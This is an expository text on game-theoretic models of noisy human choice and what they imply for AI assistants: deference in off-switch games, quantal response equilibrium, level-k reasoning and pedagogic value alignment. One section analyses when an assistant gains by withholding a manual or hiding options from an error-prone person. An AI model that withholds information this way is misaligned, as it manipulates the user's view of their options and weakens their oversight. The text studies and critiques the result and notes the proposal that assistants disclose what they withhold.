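Benavoli and colleagues also tried a model with no randomness, in which the person can't tell two options apart if their values differ by less than a fixed amount. They subtract a small penalty when this leaves her undecided. If the difference is large enough for her to notice, even an AI that is certain of her utility loses nothing by asking. The harsher conclusion, that an AI with this certainty should never defer to a fallible person, therefore depends on the assumption that she might err however much is at stake.

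Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people with random utility functions, each of whom supplied 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never consulted the person. AIs that tracked their uncertainty did, and which of three approximations they used made little difference. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulation adds little support for this, since their theorem already implies that an AI with no uncertainty won't consult a person who makes errors.

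Asking can also take time and attention. Consider an action that gains 10 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. When the AI is 90 per cent sure the action is right, consulting even a perfect judge raises the expected value by only 1, so the AI should not ask if the time and attention are worth more than that. If the AI is certain, asking gains nothing, and any time or attention it takes is a reason not to ask.

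Some apparent noise in people's choices may not be error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable, perhaps because each is better by a different value she holds. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake, and may therefore defer to her less than it should. The problem could affect language models, because the people who compare their answers usually have to choose one as better.

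### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may be the wrong one to ask if she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an AI that writes code to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. She sees only the version and the AI sees only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

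| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and consults the human only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75.

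Her rule is always right for modern code and always wrong for legacy code, which she blocks where it would help and allows where it does harm. For the AI, her ignorance works like an error rate that depends on the type of code. An AI that knew only her average error rate, 50 per cent, would not know that her answer is reliable for modern code but not for legacy code.

Giving the human more information can make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when she can see only the first digit. When she can see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code immediately and ask only about the other, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, which happens to involve fewer questions. The AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful beyond what she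 knows, and it never needs to defer if she knows nothing useful beyond what it knows.

If the AI asks the human only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues found that their results hold even if she doesn't make this inference. With such a person, however, extra information can lower the payoff she and the AI share, which can't happen when both play optimally, so an AI might help her more by giving her less information.

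### Giving a noisy person less information

Softmax can create the same incentive even when the AI has no private information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person must run a command with one of two flags. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which flag is better. A rational person would choose correctly with either.

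Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. After reading the summary, she compares an expected payoff of 4 with 0 and picks the better flag 98.2 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.928. After reading the manual, she picks that flag 99.9 per cent of the time if it is worth 7 but only 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1, for an average payoff of 3.862. The AI therefore does better by withholding the manual.

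This happens because of how the expected loss from softmax errors depends on the gap between the options, now written Δ. The loss is the gap times the chance of a mistake, Δ/(1 + e^(βΔ)). It is small when the gap is tiny, because each mistake loses little, and when the gap is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at a gap of about 1.28/β. With β = 1, learning that the gap is only 1 brings her expected loss close to the peak, and the reduction when she learns that it is 7 is too small to compensate.

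Nothing in the formula represents a document's length or difficulty, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread. The result depends on her becoming careless when she learns that the choice matters little. If she picked the wrong flag at a fixed rate q, both documents would be worth 4(1 − q) and the AI would have no reason to hide anything. Long manuals may well confuse people, but a model of that would need an error rate that depends on the document.

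The incentive also reverses if she is noisier. In this example, giving her the manual becomes the better choice once β falls below about 0.77, and Emmons and colleagues prove that for small enough β extra information never hurts a softmax chooser. An AI that assumes β = 1 and withholds the manual gains 0.07 if it is right, but loses 0.33 if her β is really 0.3. Withholding gains at most about 0.09 at any β, so it looks like a poor bet unless the AI knows β well.

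The case for hiding options, by contrast, doesn't depend on assuming that human error follows a softmax model. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees one score for each product, and the AI sees the other score for two of them. A person who chooses at random gets 1.0 on average. If the AI hides every product except the one with the highest expected value given the scores it sees, she gets about 1.21, whatever the source of her randomness. But a person who reliably picks the highest score she can see gets 1.33 on average with nothing hidden, so hiding products this way would make her worse off.

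An AI may also hide options from a person who makes no mistakes, if it has no other way to share its information with her. In another of their examples, the assistant removes incompatible software versions from a list so that she won't install one. A message would work just as well if she could receive and understand it. Emmons and colleagues propose that assistants disclose when they have withheld something and let people override the decision. This would also let her open the manual if the AI had misjudged her β.

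## What happens when each player expects the other to make mistakes?

The people in the last two sections made noisy choices among options whose values were already fixed. But in most games, the value of each option depends on what the other player does. If both players make mistakes, each has to allow for the other's.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, made this mutual allowance part of the definition of an equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily, favouring better actions, and every player has correct expectations of how noisily the others play. The logit version uses softmax. Let σ_i(a) be the probability that player i takes action a, and let v_i(a; σ₋ᵢ) be the expected payoff of that action when the other players use the probabilities σ₋ᵢ. A logit QRE is a set of probabilities that satisfies

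$$\sigma_i(a)=\frac{e^{\beta_i v_i(a;\sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta_i v_i(b;\sigma_{-i})}}$$

for every player and every action at once.

With a single noisy person, we can work out the values first and then put them into the softmax. Here each player's values depend on the other's probabilities, so we can't work out either player's values first. A solution is a fixed point, meaning that the formula returns the same probabilities we put into its right-hand side. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE exists and that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria as the errors shrink to zero.

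### One game in full

Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In asymmetric matching pennies, Row wants the outcome to be on the diagonal of the payoff table and Column wants to avoid it, so whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently.

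Let u be the probability of Up and l the probability of Left. Row earns 9l from Up and 1 − l from Down, so Up is better by 10l − 1. Column earns 1 − u from Left and u from Right, so Left is better by 1 − 2u. In a Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent between their two moves, since otherwise one of them would stop randomising, so l = 0.1 and u = 0.5.

In a logit QRE with the same β for both players,

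$$u=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(10l-1)}},\qquad l=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2u)}}$$

If β = 1 and Column starts by playing Left half the time, Up is better for Row by 4, and Row plays it 98 per cent of the time. Column responds by playing Left only 28 per cent of the time. Row then reduces Up to 85 per cent, and Column raises Left to 33 per cent. The swings shrink until Row plays Up 89 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 31 per cent of the time, when each is responding correctly to the other.

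Row plays Up 89 per cent of the time rather than 50 because Column's errors make Left more common than 10 per cent. Row's own noise does not explain the change. A noisy Row who expected Column to play Left exactly 10 per cent of the time would find Up and Down equally good and choose each half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium.

| β | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
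| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| infinity (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

Row's play moves away from the Nash equilibrium before it returns, so Row's frequencies alone don't show whether there is a little noise or a lot. Both players also earn more with β = 1 than in the Nash equilibrium. Row earns 2.59 on average instead of 0.9, and Column earns 0.65 instead of 0.5.

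### Why a player's own payoff matters

If Row's prize rises from 9 to X, Row still plays Up half the time in the Nash equilibrium, because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed. Only Column changes strategy, playing Left with probability 1/(X + 1). This is an odd prediction about people, since it implies that a larger prize for Row doesn't affect how Row plays.

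In the QRE with β = 1, Row plays Up 50 per cent of the time when the prize X is 1, 66 per cent when it is 3, 89 per cent when it is 9 and 99 per cent when it is 20. A larger prize makes Up more attractive at any given frequency of Left. In the Nash equilibrium, Column offsets this by playing Left less often, until Up is no longer the better choice. A noisy Column can't reduce Left that far. At β = 1, Column would play Left only 10 per cent of the time if Right were better by 2.2, but Right can never be better by more than 1.

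In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) proved that this own-payoff effect doesn't depend on softmax. If X rose and Row did not play Up more often, Column would have no reason to play Left less often. But with a larger prize and Column playing Left at least as often, Up would be better relative to Down than before, so Row would play it more often, which is a contradiction. The proof holds for any model in which each player chooses an action more often when its advantage grows.

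*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, a primer on QRE by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), describes a laboratory experiment that shows the effect. The experiment used the same game with 1 added to every payoff, which changes neither equilibrium. Subjects playing as Row chose Up significantly more than half the time, and those playing as Column chose Right significantly less than 90 per cent of the time. Logit QRE, with one β estimated from this game and a second version, gets both directions right but not the exact frequencies.

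### When only one side makes mistakes

The definition allows the players to have different values of β, and a person and an AI probably would. Suppose Row is a person with β = 1, Column is an AI that never errs, and both know this. The equilibrium is then exactly the Nash equilibrium. If Row played Up more than half the time, the AI would always play Right, which would make Down better for Row. If Row played Up less than half the time, the AI would always play Left, which would make Up better. Row must therefore play Up exactly half the time in equilibrium. A softmax chooser does this only when indifferent between Up and Down, so Column must play Left 10 per cent of the time.

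The person's noise therefore cannot be seen in the observed frequencies, whatever her β. The AI also earns 0.5, less than the 0.65 Column gets when its own β is 1, because a Row who knows that Column never errs has no reason to favour Up.

If we swap the roles, the person's choices are noisy again. A person who plays Column with β = 1 chooses Left at least 27 per cent of the time, even when Row always plays Up. An AI in Row's position does best by always playing Up, which earns it 2.42 on average. How much a person's errors affect the outcome thus depends on her position in the game as well as on β. Both calculations assume that the person knows how accurate the AI is, which someone encountering it for the first time is unlikely to know.

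### Where small errors can lead

Logit QRE can also help to choose between the two Nash equilibria of the sofa problem, where meeting at the wide door is worth 10 and meeting at the narrow one is worth 1. At β = 0 each player picks a door at random, so the expected value of choosing the wide door is 5 and that of choosing the narrow one is 0.5. As β rises, both players choose the wide door more often. Below a β of about 5 there is no other QRE. Above it, there is also an equilibrium near the narrow door, so QRE selects the wide door only if we also assume that play follows the path leading up from β = 0. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that following this path selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game.

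The path doesn't always lead to the outcome that is best for everyone. In a weakest-link game from the primer, each player chooses high or low effort, and everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Raising that minimum adds 1 to each player's payoff, while choosing high effort subtracts 0.4 from the player's own. With two players who start at random, choosing high effort raises a player's expected payoff by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the path leads to high effort. With three, the other two both choose high effort only a quarter of the time. Choosing high effort then lowers the expected payoff by 0.15, so the path leads to low effort, even though all three would be better off if everyone chose high.

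Noise can also reverse the effect of adding players. Suppose that one volunteer is enough to give everyone in a group a benefit of 0.8, and that volunteering costs 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people in larger groups volunteer so much less often that the chance of nobody volunteering rises from 12.5 per cent with three people to 22 per cent with twelve. In an experiment reported by Goeree and colleagues, groups with no volunteer became steadily rarer as group size grew from three to twelve. In a QRE with fixed β, each person's chance of volunteering always stays above a minimum, which is about 10 per cent at the β estimated from the experiment, so somebody in a very large group will almost certainly volunteer.

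The primer's most impressive case is a pricing experiment, because the model's predictions used a β estimated earlier from a different game. Two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, while the other had to match the lower price afterwards and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium has both charging 60, whatever the fraction. Prices averaged just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8. Logit QRE predicted 78 and 128. A seller who expects the other to overprice by mistake has less reason to set a low price, and each seller's higher prices then encourage the other to charge more. The errors may be modest, but the sellers' responses to them can move prices most of the way from 60 to 160.

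### Could QRE fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that a good fit may be very little evidence for QRE. General QRE keeps McFadden's idea that people misjudge each option by a random error, but allows the errors to follow any distribution with mean zero. Logit QRE is the case with independent, identically distributed Gumbel errors. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors need only be independent, or only identically distributed, they can be chosen to make any behaviour in any finite game a QRE, provided that every action has some chance of being played.

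In a one-person example from Goeree and colleagues, errors that average zero make the worse of two options look better 99 per cent of the time. The worse option is worth 1 and the better option is worth 2. The error on the better option is always 0, while the error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.99 and −198 with probability 0.01. The general definition allows these errors, although they are implausible as a theory of human error.

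Haile and colleagues criticise fitting QRE to one game and treating a close match as confirmation, but they add that their result "implies no critique of the QRE notion". The same theorem means that when errors are this unrestricted, an AI cannot learn anything about unknown payoffs from play in a single game.

Goeree and colleagues replied with regular QRE, which restricts the players' responses directly instead of deriving them from a model of errors. Every action must have some probability of being played, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action must become more likely when its own expected payoff rises and nothing else changes. Finally, actions with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than those with lower ones, which rules out the rigged example.

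These conditions exclude most outcomes in the worked game. Row can't play Up less than half the time, because Column would then favour Left, which would make Up the better action for Row. Since Row favours Up, Column must play Left less than half the time, but more than 10 per cent of the time, or Row would favour Down. The possible outcomes therefore have Up between 50 and 100 per cent and Left between 10 and 50 per cent, which is 20 per cent of the square. If we also require softmax with one β for both players, only the curve traced in the table above remains, and on it Row never plays Up more than about 90 per cent of the time.

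The condition that better actions are more likely to be chosen can fail even when the errors are plausible. Suppose that three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and that a person judges the last two almost exactly but is very unsure about the first, with a normally distributed error of variance 10. She picks the first option about a quarter of the time, when she greatly overestimates it, and almost never picks the second, because she almost always judges the third to be better. (The example is from Goeree and colleagues, who put the first option's share at about half, which is too high for that variance.) People who choose between familiar and unfamiliar options may well behave like this. In 2005, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people choose worse options more often than better ones, but the condition is still an empirical claim about people.

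The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both accept that QRE makes predictions only with further assumptions about errors. Haile and colleagues list regular QRE among the promising ways to test it, but they put more weight on comparing games in which the distribution of errors stays the same. For example, if removing one of a player's actions leaves the expected payoffs of the remaining actions unchanged, none of them should become less likely.

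Logit QRE has a mixed record on tests of this kind. It succeeds in the pricing experiment. But doubling every payoff has the same effect in the formula as doubling β, so in the worked game it should move Row from 89 to 86 per cent Up and Column from 31 to 19 per cent Left. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, looked for such changes in similar games and found little support for them. Their data fitted significantly better when players could differ in how noisy they were. However, allowing this difference means the model rules out fewer outcomes. In the worked game, two separate βs can reproduce every outcome inside the 20 per cent region. Haile and colleagues note that researchers typically estimate a new β for each version of a game. An AI that has learned someone's β in one task therefore can't assume it will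 apply in the next, particularly if the stakes are different.

### Errors that go together

QRE assumes that players randomise independently, but in some games their actions are correlated. At a crossing with a traffic light, for example, one driver goes exactly when the other stops. Game theorists describe such cases with correlated equilibrium, in which an imagined mediator draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey.

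Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, published in October 2026, relax this condition to allow for imperfect players, human or artificial. Let ρ be the joint distribution of everyone's actions. For every player i, recommended action a and alternative b, they require

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\rho(a,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a,a_{-i})\bigr]\le\gamma_{i,a}$$

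The left side is what player i would gain by switching from a to b, weighted by how often a is recommended. The slack γ ≥ 0 is the largest such gain the player can pass up under the model. In the worked game, under logit QRE at β = 1, the players choose Down and Left together 3.3 per cent of the time, and Down and Right 7.3 per cent. Row would gain 9 × 0.033 − 0.073, or about 0.23, by switching from Down to Up, so Row's slack for Down must be at least that large.

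Many joint distributions usually satisfy the inequalities, and correlated QRE is the one with the greatest entropy. Ziebart and colleagues used the same principle for taxi routes. For any given slacks, exactly one distribution has the greatest entropy. At least one distribution always satisfies the inequalities, because every Nash equilibrium does so even with zero slack. Two different distributions can't tie, because their average would also satisfy the inequalities and would have more entropy than either. Large enough slacks make every combination of actions equally likely, while zero slack gives the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy.

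Zhao and colleagues present their model as a generalisation of QRE, but it doesn't contain logit QRE as a special case. In the worked game, the smallest slacks that permit the logit QRE at β = 1 also permit distributions with higher entropy. The correlated QRE is one of these, with Row playing Up 62 per cent of the time and Column playing Left 36 per cent. Larger slacks can't recover the logit QRE, since they only admit more distributions with higher entropy.

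The researchers compared the two behavioural models on twelve two-by-two games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with human subjects. They also had six OpenAI language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, make single decisions in the same games. They measured fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones exactly.

| Who plays | Distributions fitted | Mean divergence, correlated QRE | Mean divergence, logit QRE |
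|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI with AI | 432 | 0.2353 | 0.2425 |
| People with AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.1001 | 0.0890 |

Correlated QRE's mean divergence from human play is 56.9 per cent lower than logit QRE's. This overstates its advantage, because it has much more freedom to fit the data. In a two-by-two game, logit QRE has one parameter, β, while correlated QRE has four slacks, one for each action of each player. The joint distribution has only three free numbers, since its four probabilities must sum to one. Correlated QRE still does not fit perfectly, because the entropy rule limits which distributions the slacks can produce, and logit QRE comes closer in three of the twelve games.

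A fairer comparison with logit QRE uses a version of correlated QRE with one slack for all actions. This version's mean divergence is 0.0072, 23 per cent below logit QRE's, and it fits better in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. Most of the headline improvement therefore comes from the additional slacks.

All of these fits are also in-sample, because the researchers scored the models on the same frequencies they had used to choose the slacks and β. The human data give separate frequencies for the first and second hundred rounds, so a stricter test would be to fit each model to the first hundred and see how well it predicts the second.

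It is also unclear what the correlation in the human data represents. Subjects met randomly chosen opponents from their group and had no mediator. Zhao and colleagues average the frequencies of several groups, which can create correlation. If Row and Column players both favour their first action in one group and their second in another, their actions will be correlated in the averaged data even if everyone randomised independently.

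The ranking reverses for play between people and AI, where logit QRE has 11.1 per cent lower mean divergence. But no person played an AI. The researchers multiplied the choice frequencies of people who had played other people by those of an AI model that had answered single prompts. This makes the two sides' choices independent, as logit QRE assumes, so the result can't show which model would better fit real games between people and AI. Any equilibrium also requires each side to respond to the other, and neither did in these constructed pairs. That may be part of why logit QRE fits them almost ten times worse than it fits human play.

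In larger games played only by AI models, correlated QRE had a lower mean divergence than logit QRE in six of seven games, and it did better in all 56 comparisons in a three-player game. It did worse in some games where the GPT-5 models nearly always chose the same action, because its entropy rule spreads probability over outcomes that hardly ever occurred.

Slacks are also harder than β for an AI to use when predicting how a person will play a new game. A β estimated in one game can be used to forecast play in another, though often poorly, whereas a slack is specific to one action in one game, and the theory has no rule for setting it when the actions change.

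## How many steps of reasoning should the AI attribute to the person?

A player in a quantal response equilibrium makes mistakes but knows exactly how often the other player makes them. People who meet an opponent for the first time can't know that. In level-k models, players choose the best action given what they expect the other player to do, but their expectations can be wrong because they reason only a few steps about each other's thinking.

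### Two thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, and the others won nothing. If the multiple is two thirds, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to write 0, because otherwise the target is below the highest guess, and whoever made that guess could improve their chances by lowering it.

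Someone who gives the other players no thought might write 50, because it is the average of random guesses or is in the middle. A person who expects everyone else in a large group to do this writes two thirds of 50, or about 33. A person who expects 33 writes 22, and one who expects 22 writes 15. After n steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. In Nagel's first rounds with this target, nobody wrote 0, and the average guess was about 37.

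In a small group, a player's own guess moves the average. A player who expects everyone else to guess 50 should guess 32.6 in a group of 15 but 28.6 in a group of three. With two players the lower guess always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose, and a player can work that out in a single step of reasoning. A guessing game between one person and one AI would therefore reveal very little about how far the person reasons.

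### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

*Level-k* applies the same idea to any game. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) defines a level-0 player as one who acts without reasoning about the opponent, and a level-k player as one who best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level k − 1. To predict a population's behaviour, the modeller also needs the share of people at each level. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, Stahl and Wilson (1994) studied one-shot games and found people who reasoned one or two steps deep, along with some who played the Nash equilibrium.

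These beliefs become stranger as k grows. A level-5 player thinks that everyone else is at level 4, although hardly anybody is. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a model in which players still think nobody reasons as far as they do, but judge the relative numbers of less sophisticated players correctly. If f(h) is the true share of people who take h steps, a k-step player believes that the share is

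$$g_k(h)=\frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}\qquad\text{for } h<k$$

and best responds to that mixture. Camerer and colleagues assume that f is a Poisson distribution, which needs only one parameter, the average number of steps. They found that an average of about 1.5 suits many games. In the guessing game, this gives:

| Steps | Share of people | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
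| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |

A two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy expects 40 per cent of the others to guess 50 on average and 60 per cent to guess 33. That makes an average of 40, so she guesses 27. Further steps change the guess less and less, because each adds only a small group to the mixture.

Level-k and QRE can lead an AI to very different choices. In the matching pennies game of the previous section, where Row wins 9 for Up and Left, suppose that level 0 chooses at random. Row then plays Up at levels 1 and 2, Down at levels 3 and 4, and Up again at levels 5 and 6. An AI playing Column should choose Right against a level-2 person and Left against a level-3 person, so one extra step of reasoning by the person reverses the AI's best action. QRE's predictions don't cycle like this, because it assumes that each player's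 expectations match the other's play. In the sofa problem, the number of steps hardly matters. The wide door is the better choice against someone who picks at random, so level 1 chooses it, and so does every higher level.

The two kinds of error can also occur together. A quantal cognitive hierarchy replaces each best response with a softmax. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes a family of models in which players choose noisily and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this family.

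### How much depends on level 0

Every level responds, directly or indirectly, to level 0, so a mistake about level 0 affects all the others. If level 0 in the guessing game starts from 100 instead of 50, levels 0 to 3 guess 100, 67, 44 and 30. A guess of 30 is then three steps deep, whereas from 50 it is between one and two. Nagel could check the starting point by changing the target to four thirds of the average. If level 0 started from 100, every level would then guess 100, but people's guesses clustered at lower numbers, as a start from 50 predicts.

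Most games have no such check, and modellers usually assume that level 0 picks every action with equal probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, object that even a thoughtless player wouldn't often pick an action that is terrible for everyone. They tried simple rules that use the payoffs but don't predict what the other player will try to achieve, such as choosing the action with the best possible outcome, the best worst case, or the fairest possible result.

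The rule chosen for level-0 behaviour changes how strategic people appear to be. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted their models to 142 games from ten studies. When they assumed that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, they estimated that 37 per cent of players were at level 0. With their richest version of level 0, the estimate from the same data was 65 per cent. This can happen because the same choice can fit different levels under different rules. In the sofa problem, a level-0 person who goes for the biggest prize heads for the wide door, and so does a level-1 person who expects the other player to choose at random.

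A flexible enough level 0 can contain the strategic reasoning it is supposed to exclude. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved this of an earlier neural network that learned level-0 behaviour from data. The part labelled level 0 could work out which action offered the opponent the highest possible payoff and respond to it. Their own network first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number, such as the sum or the difference. They proved that it therefore cannot both predict the opponent's choice from the opponent's payoffs and respond in its own interest. With one strategic level added, it predicted people's choices about as well as the earlier network.

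Researchers have also tried to observe level 0 directly, with conflicting results. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe one experiment in which people had to commit to a quick first guess, on the theory that quick guesses are level 0. Those guesses were not clearly different from random choice. In another experiment, teammates sent each other arguments for a guess. The level-0 guesses in those arguments were not uniform, but people who reasoned further had a good idea of what those guesses were.

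It is also doubtful that a level 0 measured in one game applies to the next. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, gave people the same labelled options in three games: matching another player, avoiding a match, and hide and seek. If level 0 depends only on which label stands out, it should be the same in all three, but the predictions they derived from this assumption failed. Crawford, in *“Fatal attraction” and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames*, replied to their criticism of an earlier level-k model of hide and seek. The predictions may instead have failed because people reason to different depths in different games. Either way, an AI would have to estimate the person's behaviour afresh in each new game.

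### One step ahead, but only one

The AI may do worse if it reasons too deeply. A level-k player is prepared for an opponent exactly one level below, and *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) warns that it may do badly against anyone else. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of language-model agents that repeatedly chose A or B and scored only when their choices differed. Pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points every time. Two agents at the same level, or one at level 0 with one at level 2, averaged between 0 and 22.

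Suppose two players each choose A or B and want to choose differently. If level 0 picks A, level 1 picks B to differ from it, and level 2 picks A to differ from level 1. Levels 0 and 2 therefore clash, even though level 2 reasons through more steps. Mu and colleagues built an agent that predicts its partner's next move at levels 0, 1 and 2 and relies more on whichever level has predicted best so far. In this game the agent can't distinguish level 0 from level 2, but this doesn't matter because both make the same choice.

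*Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) advises against overestimating how deeply a person reasons. In a negotiation game, the benefits of deeper reasoning diminished after about three levels, against both people and other agents. The paper suggests that a person usually reasons at level one or uses a shortcut, in which case level two would be deep enough for the AI.

### Doing the task and teaching the robot

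In an assistance game, the person and the robot want the same outcome, and the natural level 0 is a *literal person*, who does the task as if the robot learned nothing from her actions. A *literal robot* infers her goal on the assumption that she is acting this way. A *teaching person* chooses actions partly for what the literal robot will infer from them, and a *teaching-aware robot* expects her to do so.

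*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* showed that teaching can help a robot infer a person's goal in a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach, which only the salad needs. A literal robot doesn't understand why she waits, while a teaching-aware robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to remove any doubt, and makes soup. With four recipes and β = 5, the teaching pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal pair. At β = 1, the person acts almost at random and can't teach much, so the figures were only 29 and 24 per cent.

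That solution requires finding a fixed point, where the person's teaching and the robot's interpretation are each correct given the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead stop after four steps of reasoning, from the literal person to the teaching-aware robot, and ask when four steps are enough.

### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

In the block-building game from the first section, two blocks are already in place. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared payoff and each wrong one subtracts 1. The robot initially assigns probability b to the person wanting A.

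A perfectly rational literal person always puts her block at the side if she wants A, but only half the time if she wants B. When the literal robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid \text{side})=\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is 0.2, the robot's belief in A rises to at most one third. Assuming that the person is more rational can't raise this ceiling, because the formula already describes the limit in which β is infinite. A lower β makes the evidence weaker, since someone who wants A might miss the side by mistake. More generally, if k actions are best for A and the same k are among m that are best for B, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If k and m are equal, the ceiling is b, so the robot learns nothing.

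When b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot completes B whatever the person does, as it did with a prior of 0.3 in the first section. Another action with the same meaning would double the odds on A again, but the robot's block finishes the shape before the person can take one.

A teaching person considers how the literal robot will respond. Suppose b = 0.2 and the robot chooses by softmax with β = 1. After a block at the side, the robot assigns A probability one third and puts its own block at the side 34 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of B and puts its own block at the side 88 per cent of the time. If the person wants B, starting on top is worth 1.76 and starting at the side 1.32. If she wants A, starting at the side is worth 0.68 and starting on top −0.24. Her best first move is therefore on top for B and at the side for A. A teaching-aware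 robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher becomes certain of A when it sees a block at the side, however small b is.

The calculation works only if the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did, both starting positions would be worth 2 to a teacher who wanted B and 0 to one who wanted A, so neither teacher would have a reason to prefer one position. As the literal robot becomes more accurate, the advantage of teaching shrinks exponentially, and the teacher needs a higher β to choose the better start equally often. In the example, a teacher who wants B needs a β of about 5 to start on top nine times in ten. If the literal robot had β = 10 instead of 1, she would need a β of about 860 to do the same.

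### When can the robot expect to be taught?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four steps reach the best possible pair of policies under certain conditions. One condition is that no action is a best signal for two different goals. Another is that the pair can earn as much while teaching as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Finally, the certainty holds only in the limit as the person's β goes to infinity. When β = 1 for both the person and the imagined robot, a block at the side raises the teaching-aware robot's belief only from 0.2 to about 0.31. If the person's β is 5, the belief reaches 0.71.

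Many assistance games fail these conditions. In the paperclip example, the person gave up 0.02 on her own turn to guide the robot, so teaching wasn't free, and her three actions couldn't identify every possible value of θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks for separate signals and free teaching before relying on the result. But they tested it in a simulation of the block game, so the test doesn't show whether people teach this way.

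The hierarchy also needs level 0 to provide a starting point. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* describes a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If the buttons have no other effect, a literal person is indifferent between them, so the literal robot learns nothing from her choice. A teaching person then has no reason to prefer either button, and further steps of reasoning don't help. People would match the colours because that pairing stands out, but the payoffs contain nothing about colour.

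### Which wrong guess is safer?

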